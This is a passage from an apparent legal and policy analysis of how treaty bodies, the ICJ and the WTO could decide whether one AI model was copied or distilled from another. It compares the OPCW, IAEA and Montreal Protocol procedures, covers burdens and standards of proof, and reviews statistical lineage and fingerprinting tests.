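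Claims by State C's own companies may be a more immediate expense. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that a Copenhagen court awarded damages to the network operator TDC NET after the state made it remove Huawei equipment. The court found that the removal went beyond regulation. A hospital or bank in State C that had built its systems on S might make the same argument under domestic law, without relying on a treaty or defending how the firm in State B trained the model.

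## A treaty organization's compliance procedure

Unlike the forums described so far, a treaty organization could be designed to decide whether one model descends from another. Its members would agree on the rule, hire technical staff to investigate suspected breaches and give a council the power to find a breach. No AI treaty has such a procedure, but several arms control and environmental treaties do, and State A and State B would probably borrow from them. They would have to choose who establishes the facts, how many votes a finding needs and whether the accused state can vote on its own case.

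### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers this convention, which took effect in 1997. All the parties sit in its Conference and 41 of them in its Executive Council, while a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. If the convention covered AI models, State A could take its complaint about Model S through the steps in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*:

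1. State A asks State B for an explanation, which State B must give within 10 days.
2. State A asks the Council to obtain one. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and State B again has 10 days.
3. If the answer is inadequate, State A can have the Council demand more. The Council may also have experts examine the available evidence and report on the facts.
4. State A can request a special session of the Council, or of the whole Conference if 60 days have not settled the matter.

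State A could also request a challenge inspection at any point. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither State A nor State B takes part in that vote. After the inspection, the Council considers whether State B broke the convention and whether State A abused its right to request one.

On other matters of substance, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference to suspend a state's rights if the state misses a deadline set by the Council. The Conference can also recommend collective measures against serious violations, and it must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Article XIV covers ordinary disputes between parties, who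 can take them to the International Court of Justice if both agree. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that a state cannot use Article XIV to bypass the compliance procedure.

The OPCW has penalized one state, Syria. In April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for dropping sarin on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*, the sarin shared a unique chemical signature with samples that the OPCW had kept from Syria's declared stockpile. This comparison was, in effect, a lineage test, and it was possible only because Syria had earlier handed over material.

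In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Condemns Syrian Regime over Sarin Attacks* gives the vote as 29 for and 3 against, with 9 abstentions, so the motion would have failed with two fewer supporters. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The Oman Observer lists Syria among the 15, so Syria voted on its own suspension but could not block it. The Conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and the motion would have failed if abstentions had counted.

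Syria lost its right to vote and hold office in the Conference and the Council. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty largely symbolic. The OPCW (2023) later added collective measures, including restrictions on chemical transfers to Syria. The procedure identified who was responsible, but Syria moved back towards compliance only after rebels overthrew the Assad government and the new government began to cooperate. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026.

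The organization treated its most powerful members more gently. When it became clear that Russia and the United States would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, the parties negotiated for more than a year. Trapp notes that the resulting decision required timetables and regular reports, but mentioned compliance only in the preamble and avoided referring to Article XII. Russia finished destroying its weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Because the states with the most to hide would also be the hardest to punish, the parties to an AI treaty would probably be tempted to show similar leniency.

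### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its Director General reports suspected breaches to its 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can find non-compliance by a simple majority of the votes cast for or against, and it reports such findings to the Security Council. An accused state that sits on the Board may vote.

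| Case | For, against, abstaining | What followed at the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | A call to comply; sanctions only in 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | Nothing yet, because the Board delayed its report |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | A discussion but no action |
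| Iran, June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Earlier sanctions returned in September, under a separate procedure |

If the Board needed two-thirds of all its members, as the OPCW's Council does, a motion would require 24 votes and three of these five would have failed. A simple majority makes a finding much easier to reach, but also easier to dismiss as the opinion of one bloc. Even after a finding, the Security Council's permanent members can veto any penalty. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 vote, so a finding that leads to no agreed penalty can still help a state justify using force.

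An AI treaty could usefully borrow a clause from the IAEA's standard inspection agreement that lets the agency's Board report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. In 1993, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and North Korea refused them access to two sites that could have settled the matter. The Board did not need to prove that a bomb programme existed. Under a similar clause, a council could act against State B for withholding the firm's training records without first deciding that S derives from T.

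### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A party can report another to the treaty's secretariat, and the accused party normally has three months to reply. A party can also report itself if it has tried to comply and cannot. An Implementation Committee of ten parties examines the case and makes recommendations. A party involved in the case may not help write or adopt them. The Meeting of the Parties then decides, usually by consensus, although its rules allow a two-thirds vote. The Meeting can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend a party's rights under the treaty.

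Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop producing CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by the January 1996 deadline. The other parties overrode its objections and adopted a decision that restricted its CFC exports and linked aid to better reporting. Foreign donors paid to close the factories, and Russia ended production in 2000.

A later episode resembles the dispute over Model S more closely because private firms were responsible. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance.

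This approach would work best if State B's government had not known about the firm's conduct and was willing to stop it. State A could offer to help trace resellers, and State B could accept without admitting a breach. The approach would not work if State B's own intelligence service had stolen T's weights. It would also be slow. The increase in CFC-11 emissions went unreported for about five years, longer than the commercial life of most AI models.

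### The fullest draft for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text with commentary. Its authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

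The draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body of inspectors and other specialists. The Council's first members are the United States and China. It appoints the technical body's director-general, approves challenge inspections and can veto the body's decisions. Other countries can join the treaty without gaining a seat on the Council.

Article XI covers disputes. The accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If this does not settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the Council, which may ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the accused give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

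Article XII defines those actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A single party may take them against any country on "credible evidence" that someone there is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Unless the case is urgent, the party should first try measures such as sanctions. Its response must be necessary and proportionate. It does not need the Council's permission, and the Council reviews the action only after it has begun.

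### Can the accused state veto a finding?

An accused state that sits on the Council can almost certainly block a ruling against it. Article III requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions". The draft does not define "proactive", and a lawyer could argue that ruling on someone else's complaint is reactive and so needs only a majority. That would make no difference while the Council has two members, since both must agree to form a majority, but it might matter if a third state joined. Article X expressly requires consensus for challenge inspections, so the accused member can also block the search for evidence.

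If the United States brought its accusation about Kimi K3 under this draft, China would have to provide clarification within five days. It could then refuse an inspection and vote against a finding. The draft does not bar the disputing states from voting, and adding such a rule would leave nobody to vote. The Council would need several more members, or the treaty would have to send disputes between the two powers to outside arbitrators.

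A country without a Council seat has no veto, and the United States and China can together find it in breach whatever the other parties think. In practice, it would be safe as long as either of them was willing to protect it.

The voting rule also protects a Council member that uses force. If it bombs a data centre and the Council reviews the strike, it can block a finding that the strike was disproportionate. The draft therefore lets either of the two powers act alone on an accusation against the other, but makes the accusation almost impossible to adjudicate. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, though they concede that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires. Short deadlines seem unlikely to persuade either side to wait if both know in advance that the Council will not rule.

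The complainant would still have useful information after a deadlock. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, so neither could use a veto to keep existing declarations, monitoring data or inspection reports from the other.

### What clause would make derivation a breach?

The draft restricts how much computation developers use and which methods they apply. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Copying T's weights involves no training, so it breaks none of these limits. Averaging T's weights with another model's probably does not count as a training run either, because the draft defines a training run as a process that *optimizes* a model's weights. A light fine-tune would stay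 below every threshold.

The draft comes closer to covering distillation. Developers must disclose all their training data for runs above 10²² operations, so inspectors might recognise T's answers in it. Developers must also use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could leave distillation off it. That would ban distillation from every teacher, including a developer's own models, but hosting a student trained before the treaty would still not be a breach.

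State A would need a separate article, perhaps along these lines:

> 1. No Party shall make, host, use or transfer a derivative of a listed model without the consent of the Party that listed it. Each Party shall take reasonable steps to prevent others from doing so within its jurisdiction.
> 2. A derivative is a model (a) whose weights come wholly or partly from those of a listed model, regardless of later changes; or (b) whose developer used false credentials or evaded a block to obtain a listed model's answers, grades or selections, and trained the model with them.
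> 3. A Party lists a model by registering a cryptographic hash of its weights with the technical body.

The first paragraph separates State B's own conduct from its duty to control private firms. The chemical weapons treaty makes this distinction less clearly. Trapp points out that if a citizen uses a chemical weapon while fighting abroad, the treaty does not specify whether the citizen's state has broken the ban, failed to enforce it or merely been unable to act.

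The second paragraph covers grading and filtering as well as direct training on T's answers. It leaves out later generations of distilled models, so a company that innocently trained on S's published answers would not be in breach. Anyone who fine-tuned a renamed copy of T would still be in breach, because some of T's weights would remain.

The hash in the third paragraph is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It lets State A prove later that the file it submits for comparison is the one it registered, without giving the technical body a copy that someone could steal. If a complainant did not have to register T before S appeared, a dishonest one could download S, fine-tune it and present the result as the original from which S was copied.

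State A should put these rules in a separate article, not in Article IV with the draft's training limits, and Article XII should not apply to them. Under Article II, unauthorised development that exceeds those limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and Article XII then allows military action. A derivation rule in Article IV could therefore turn a commercial complaint about copied answers into a legal basis for bombing a data centre.

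### Technical findings and political votes

Trapp sets three conditions for a technical finding to be useful in a compliance decision. The test must bear directly on the legal question, use generally accepted methods with known margins of error, and come with agreed criteria for interpreting the result. A comparison of T's and S's weights could probably meet all three. There is not yet a generally accepted way to test for distillation, and a finding that the firm used false accounts would rest mostly on logs from T's developer.

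The OPCW sends samples to outside laboratories that must regularly pass its proficiency tests. An AI treaty organization could test laboratories in the same way, using pairs of models whose ancestry only the organizers know. A laboratory that mistook independently trained models for derivatives would lose its accreditation. The technical body would also have to confirm that it was examining the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this as a main difficulty in testing another country's models, and estimates that most of the verification methods it reviews need years of development. Confirming this is easy for S, because anyone can download it. If State B's firm had kept S private, the inspectors would have to take the firm's word for which file it was running.

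States may dispute a finding for political reasons even when the science is good. Trapp describes how the OPCW's Council became divided once a joint investigation with the UN began to blame Syrian forces for attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of that investigation in the Security Council, while the OPCW's Council received two incompatible draft decisions and could not agree on a response. In 2018 a majority of the Conference gave the OPCW's own staff the task of identifying those responsible. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that opponents of the 2021 suspension questioned the new team's legitimacy, and that Russia accused the team of exceeding its mandate.

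Governments should not vote on whether S descends from T. A vote cannot make a lineage test more reliable, and states that depend on State A or State B will vote with the state they depend on. The treaty could let the technical body's finding stand unless two-thirds of the Council, excluding the disputing states, rejected it within 30 days. The chemical weapons treaty uses a similar rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless the Council stops them. The Council would still decide whether State B had taken reasonable steps and what the consequences should be, since those decisions involve law and political judgment. State B might accept this procedure for copied weights, but it would have good reason to refuse it for distillation until independent laboratories had shown that distillation tests work.

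### How far diplomacy has come

Governments are a long way from creating any of this. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States and China did not, so the Call binds neither government in the actual dispute. It also has no procedure for finding a breach.

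Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is very little time compared with the chemical weapons treaty, which governments negotiated for more than a decade and which took effect more than four years after it opened for signature. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses research in general and cannot investigate a particular model.

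The United States and China have discussed narrower subjects. Their officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chengdu talks in July dealt with distillation directly but settled nothing.

The United States and China could still adopt the first step of the chemical weapons procedure without a treaty, a council or inspectors. Each would promise to answer a written question about a named model within ten days, and perhaps to let a jointly chosen expert comment on the answer. The United States could then ask which accounts Moonshot had used to reach Claude, and China could ask which American companies it believes have distilled Chinese models. Both governments would have to put in writing claims they have so far made mostly in press statements, though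 neither answer would settle a dispute.

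## Who must prove derivation, and to what standard

Any forum that hears State A's complaint will probably have to decide the origin of Model S on incomplete evidence. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains in doubt, and the standard of proof determines how much doubt the forum will accept. A lineage test can reduce that doubt, but its p-value does not by itself meet any legal standard.

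### Who has to prove what

International courts expect whoever asserts a fact to prove it. In *US – Wool Shirts* (1997), a dispute over American limits on imports from India, the WTO's Appellate Body observed that judicial settlement could hardly work if merely making a claim counted as proof. State A must therefore prove that S derives from T. State B may deny this without showing how the firm trained S. But if State B claims, for example, that S learned its skills from a particular public dataset, it must support that claim.

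In a WTO dispute, the complainant must first make a prima facie case, which the panel must accept unless the respondent effectively refutes it. The burden then shifts to the respondent, which loses if it cannot produce enough evidence in reply. The Appellate Body has said that the amount of evidence needed varies by case. *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption into WTO Dispute Settlement* (Barcelo, 2008) calls these terms "disturbingly ambiguous" and warns that a panel might read them as demanding overwhelming proof. State A should therefore present its full case at the start rather than rely on State B failing to answer a weak one.

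A party that invokes an exception must prove that it applies, so State A can bear the burden even when it is the respondent. If State B challenges State A's ban on S, State B only has to show that the ban breaks a trade rule. If State A replies that the ban enforces its laws against theft, State A must prove the facts behind that defence, which in practice include where S came from.

What counts as an exception is not always obvious. India argued in *Wool Shirts* that the United States had to justify its import limits because the clause permitting them was an exception. The Appellate Body treated the clause as part of a negotiated balance of rights, so India had to prove the breach. The draft article on derivatives suggested earlier is open to the same dispute, because it forbids hosting a derivative "without the consent" of the state that listed the original. State A might have to prove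 that it never consented, which is hard if several agencies can grant licences. The treaty should require State B to produce the consent.

### How convinced each forum must be

The ICJ sets its highest standard of proof for the gravest charges. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities and Serbia for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICJ (2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence both for the acts of genocide and for attributing them to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required proof at a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the allegation.

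Copying a model is far less serious than genocide, so State A can reasonably ask for a lower standard of proof. In deciding what compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the ICJ (2022) said that the standard may vary with the case and the gravity of the acts. It also required less certainty about the amount of damage than about responsibility. Bills's thesis on the Court's practice contrasts the strict standard for grave allegations with a flexible one that depends on context. The Court would probably demand strong proof that State B's intelligence service stole T, and somewhat weaker proof that State B neglected to investigate a private firm. No judgment has settled the standard for trade secrets or AI models.

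State A's other difficulty is that much of the evidence is in State B. *Corfu Channel*, a case about British ships that struck mines in Albanian waters, helps State A somewhat. The ICJ (1949) held that Albania's control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof. But because such control often prevents a victim from obtaining direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

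The judgment shows which circumstantial evidence the Court found sufficient. Britain's main witness said he had seen men load mines onto two Yugoslav ships, but the Court did not consider this proof that those ships had laid the mines off Albania. Nor did it accept Albania's alliance with Yugoslavia as proof. The evidence that Albania knew about the mines was much stronger. Albania watched the channel closely enough to fire on passing ships, and whoever laid the mines had spent at least two hours within sight of its lookout posts. Afterwards, Albania protested about the British minesweeping but not about the minefield, and it opened no inquiry.

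In the case of Model S, a witness who saw the employee copy a file would not prove that the file became S. Nor would a close relationship between State B and the firm prove that State B knew. State A would do better to show that State B's regulator inspected the firm's data centre, received a list of suspicious accounts and never asked the firm about them. State B could not simply reply that it knew nothing, because under *Corfu Channel* a state may have to explain what happened on its territory and what it did to find out.

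Arbitrators often apply the balance of probabilities, asking which account is more likely, though some require stronger proof when a party alleges fraud. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) lists a similar standard, the "preponderance" of the evidence, in its survey of the ICJ. Even this standard is higher than the "reasonable cause" that suffices for a US Entity List designation.

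| Claim | Who must prove that S derives from T | Likely standard |
|---|---|---|
| State A says at the ICJ that State B's agents stole T and built S from it | State A | High, and "fully conclusive" if the Court considers the charge exceptionally grave |
| State A says at the ICJ that State B let a firm build S unlawfully | State A | A level of certainty that suits the charge |
| State A complains at the WTO that State B let a firm misuse T's secrets to make S | State A, to the extent that its claim relies on S | A prima facie case that State B fails to rebut |
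| State B challenges a ban at the WTO and State A pleads theft | State A | The same |
| An investor challenges a ban and State C pleads theft | State C | Usually the balance of probabilities |

Courts also give some sources more weight than others. In the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the ICJ repeated that it treats evidence with caution if it was prepared for the case or comes from a single source. It prefers evidence recorded at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it pays particular attention to admissions. Anthropic's original account logs would fit that preference well, but the court would be cautious about them because they come from one interested company. The published papers in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to prepare training material are good examples of admissions, though they contain nothing about Kimi K3.

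In the same judgment, the Court gave no weight to a prosecutor's decision to charge someone with genocide, because a charge is only one party's allegation. It treated factual findings made after a full trial as "highly persuasive", because the accused had been able to test the evidence. A conviction of the employee who smuggled out T's weights would therefore help State A much more than an intelligence advisory or a sanctions listing, though State A would still have to connect the stolen file to S.

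### When a party refuses to produce evidence

If State B will not hand over the firm's training records, State A can ask for an adverse inference, a finding against State B based on its refusal. *Canada – Aircraft* (1999) gives the best account of how this works. Brazil had accused Canada of subsidising sales of regional jets, and the panel asked Canada for the terms on which its export-credit agency had financed one airline's purchase. Canada refused, saying that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case and that the panel's confidentiality rules were inadequate.

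The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses. A panel can ask for information at any stage, and the parties must answer promptly and fully. Canada had itself proposed most of the confidentiality rules. The Appellate Body also explained that an adverse inference is a conclusion the panel can reasonably draw from the refusal and the other facts, not a punishment for refusing. Canada evidently had the documents, they were relevant, and nobody else could supply them.

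Yet Brazil lost on this point because the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding of "not proven". It said that it might well have drawn the inference itself, but that the panel had discretion not to. A state can therefore win even if it withholds important evidence without justification.

Bosnia also got little help from the ICJ when Serbia blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, calling them military secrets. Bosnia argued that Serbia should therefore have to disprove attribution. The Court did not reverse the burden or order Serbia to produce the full text, pointing out that Bosnia had extensive evidence from the UN criminal tribunal. It said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions. In the distillation variant, State B would likewise point to the other side's evidence, since T's developer has its own logs of what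 the accounts collected.

A newer ICJ judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), delivered on November 19, may be a better guide. It discusses Myanmar's "non-co-operation" as a matter of evidential weight, separately from the burden of proof. This suggests that a state's refusal to cooperate can make the other side's evidence more persuasive without obliging the state to prove its innocence. According to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026), the Court had never before condemned a state for genocide. EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) compares the judgment with the Court's earlier cases on Bosnia and Croatia. State A's lawyers should check the new judgment before relying on the old one.

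To obtain an adverse inference, State A should ask for specific records, such as the list of data sources for S's last month of training. It should show that the firm keeps such records and that State B's law lets the government demand them. It should also offer confidentiality rules that a reasonable developer could accept. If State B still refuses, the tribunal could infer that the records do not support State B's account. The stronger inference, that the records would show several million of T's answers, needs other supporting evidence.

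Treaty drafters can make an adverse inference more likely. Under an annex to the WTO's subsidies agreement, panels "should draw adverse inferences" when a party does not cooperate in gathering information about the effects of certain subsidies. An AI treaty could adopt that wording for training records. The rule should apply equally to State A, which may be just as reluctant to let an examiner use T's weights or see its developer's logs.

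### Experts, closed sessions and secret intelligence

A tribunal can appoint its own experts when it trusts neither side's. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ sent two naval officers to the Yugoslav port from which the mines had allegedly come, and relied on experts to estimate how long the minelaying had taken. In the case between Congo and Uganda, the ICJ (2020) had its experts file a written report and let both governments comment on it. The Court stressed that appointing the experts did not prejudge any issue in the case.

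In a separate opinion published by the ICJ (2020), one judge argued that the experts' instructions unfairly helped one party meet its burden of proof. State B could object in the same way if a tribunal hired specialists to look for a link that State A had failed to establish. The objection would be weaker if State A had already produced a credible test result and the experts only had to check it.

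The WTO has enforced a related limit on experts, who may help a panel understand a party's case but may not make the case for it. In a dispute over Japanese rules on farm products, a panel ruled against Japan because of an alternative measure that the panel's experts had mentioned but the United States had never raised. The Appellate Body reversed that finding. If State A alleges only that the firm copied T's weights, and the expert concludes that the firm distilled T, the panel may be unable to uphold the complaint, so State A should allege both copying and distillation from the start.

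The tribunal should set the experts' instructions before anyone runs a test. The instructions should name the models and the test, define a positive result, and describe the comparison models. Otherwise each side can try several tests and report only the one that favors its case. An inspection agreement should govern how the experts get access to a firm's unpublished weights.

Closed sessions protect trade secrets from the public and from competitors, but the other party can normally attend, which makes intelligence difficult to use as evidence. State A may be unwilling to show State B a report that would expose its source, and State B cannot answer a report it has not seen. An American court reviewing a sanctions order can read classified material that the sanctioned firm never sees, but the ICJ has no general procedure of that kind, and WTO rules forbid either side from communicating with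 a panel without the other.

State A has three reasonable ways around this:

- *It can give State B an unclassified summary*, as it could before imposing sanctions, with enough dates and account names for the firm to contradict it.
- *It can let a jointly chosen examiner see the original.* The examiner would report on whether the material supports the summary and answer questions from both sides.
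- *It can use the intelligence only as a lead.* If a source says that the firm used a certain reseller, T's developer can search its own logs for that reseller's accounts and present those instead.

The last option is usually the best because the tribunal does not have to trust anyone's intelligence service. The United States could have done this with its claim that Moonshot ran an internal platform for switching between access methods. If the claim is right, the switching should have left traces in Anthropic's logs. If State A will not do any of these things, the tribunal should decide the case without the intelligence.

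A state may also withhold its own secrets without losing the case. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal because it could judge the navy's conduct from the ships' actions.

### A test that puts a number on distillation

In the distillation variant, State A needs a test of what S learned. The test described earlier for K3 uses the teacher to score the suspect's answers. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) instead measures how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning. The study also shows how an error rate arises.

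1. Chen and Du had a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 500 questions with step-by-step reasoning.
2. They fine-tuned 100 comparison models from one small base model, Llama-3.2-3B, each on a random half of the questions. Fifty learned from the teacher's reasoning. The other fifty learned only from reference answers that the teacher had not written.
3. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). For each question they calculated whether the result looked more like the distilled group or the independent group, and then added up the 500 results.
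4. They compared the suspect's total with those of the independent models.

If *M* is the number of independent comparison models and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect model, the p-value is (1 + *k*) / (*M* + 1). With 50 comparison models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. If one comparison model scores at least as high as the suspect model, the p-value rises to 2/51, or about 0.04, and the result is no longer significant at the 0.02 level.

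The test caught every distilled suspect at that level and flagged no independent one. Single questions were only slightly better than guessing at telling the two groups apart, but all 500 together separated them completely. When Chen and Du trained suspects on paraphrased reasoning, the scores fell, though the test still caught them at a looser level of 0.05. They do not report how many separate suspects they trained, so the perfect result may rest on few cases.

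They acknowledge three limits, all of which would matter in a real dispute:

- *Cost.* Somebody has to fine-tune all the comparison models. K3 has about 900 times as many parameters as the models in the study.
- *Knowledge of the training data.* The test assumes that the suspect trained on the questions the examiner uses. T's developer would have to identify the firm's accounts in its logs and take the questions from there.
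- *The same training procedure.* The test assumes that the suspect's developer trained it in the same way as the comparison models. State B's firm will not have followed the examiner's recipe, and may not disclose its own.

The independent models in the comparison group were trained on reference answers, not on another AI model's reasoning. A real developer might have trained S on reasoning from its own older models or from a published model. S might then predict T's reasoning better than the comparison models do, even if it learned nothing from T. An examiner should include comparison models trained on reasoning from other sources, and State B's lawyers should insist on it.

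### From a p-value to a probability

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the firm's model is independent of T, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 98% chance that the firm distilled T. To estimate that chance, the tribunal also needs a starting estimate based on the other evidence.

Suppose that evidence suggests a 10% chance. Imagine 1,000 disputes like this one. In 100 of them the suspect is a distilled model, and the test catches all 100. In the other 900 it is innocent, but the test flags 2% of them, or 18. The test has flagged 118 models, and 100 of those are distilled, which is about 85%. In general, if *p* is the starting estimate, *d* the share of distilled models that the test catches and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability after a positive result is

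*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

An 85% probability would satisfy a tribunal that applies the balance of probabilities. The ICJ has never expressed "fully conclusive" as a percentage, but 85% is surely not enough. If a tribunal wanted 99%, and the prior probability was 10%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.11%. Since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*M* + 1), the examiner would need about 890 independent comparison models instead of 50. The distilled group could stay smaller, because the p-value is calculated only from the independent models.

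| Starting estimate | After a positive result at 2% | After a positive result at 0.11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 90% |
| 10% | 85% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the test catches every distilled model. If it caught 80%, the 85% figure would fall only to 82%. An error in the false-positive rate for models like S would matter much more. If the comparison models differ from S in a way that affects the score, the true rate could be well above 2%, and adding hundreds more models of the same kind would not correct the error.

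The starting estimate will be controversial. Each side can propose its own, and the expert can report the result for several starting estimates, as in the table. The tribunal must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the account logs have already raised its estimate from 10% to 50%, it cannot count them again after the test.

Screening many models also raises the risk of a false accusation. If State A tests 40 innocent models at the 2% level, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, assuming the errors are independent. Errors may be correlated among models that share training data, but the expected number of false accusations is still 0.8. To keep the overall risk at 2% or below, State A would have to test each model at the 0.05% level, which requires about 2,000 comparison models.

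Testing one suspect model against many possible teachers raises the same problem. If K3 was not derived from any of the 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly targeted, testing it against all of them at the 2% level would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one match, on the same assumption. State A should disclose every test it ran, including those that found no match.

### Stronger tests: weights, training order and planted marks

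If the firm copied T's weights, State A can use much stronger tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models to see whether they were trained from separate random starting points. It tested all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every related pair, even after extensive fine-tuning of one of the models. The test gives exact p-values under certain assumptions about how the models were built and trained. These hold whatever data each model learned from, so State B could not explain a match by saying that both developers had used the same public text. A second version can handle deliberate disguise and changes of architecture, but does not give exact p-values.

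The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues does not require the suspect's weights. Models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If T's developer shuffled its data, only a model that descends from T's training run should reflect the order of examples in that run. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model, so a firm that tried to evade the test this way would end up with a worse model.

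The method has even produced strong evidence that the creators of a widely used research model trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one they documented. T's developer would not have to reveal all its training data, since Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using only a part that the developer is willing to disclose, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

If the chance of a coincidental match is one in 100 million, it is far more likely that somebody tested the wrong file or altered the training record. State A should therefore register hashes of both T's weights and its training order. The evidence covers fine-tuned and merged models but not distilled students, so State A cannot assume that the test would work on distilled students.

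To help prove distillation, T's developer could plant a statistical mark in T's answers in advance. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to select some of the possible next words in each context and make the teacher choose them slightly more often. A student that trains on the teacher's answers picks up the same preference. Suppose the key favours half of all words, and S chooses favoured words 51% of the time across 34,000 test contexts. Their formula gives a p-value of about 0.0011, which is low enough for the 99% example above without any comparison models.

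Their experiments were less decisive. On a set of maths problems, their method reached a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an older method at the same answer quality. T's developer would also have to plant the mark before the firm collected its answers, and deposit a hash of the key with a neutral body. Otherwise State B could argue that the developer had tried many keys and picked one that happened to match S.

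A lawyer should ask which error a test controls. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say that most lineage methods offer no proven control of errors. Their own method produces a list of possible ancestors and guarantees, given enough test prompts, that the list will include all the true ones at least 95% of the time. This limits the chance of missing an ancestor but not the chance of wrongly naming a model as one. In their experiments the lists were short and mostly accurate, but a list naming every candidate would also satisfy the guarantee.

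### What a match leaves open

A match does not show what the firm knew or intended, because the firm might have bought a training dataset from a reseller that claimed to have written the answers itself. This matters under the American sanctions law that requires a firm to have known about the theft. State A would need messages, contracts or invoices showing that the firm knew where the data came from or ignored clear warnings.

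If a treaty forbids making derivatives from a certain date onward, State A must also show when the firm trained S, which a test of the finished model will rarely reveal. Saved versions of the model from different stages of training would help if the tribunal can trust their dates.

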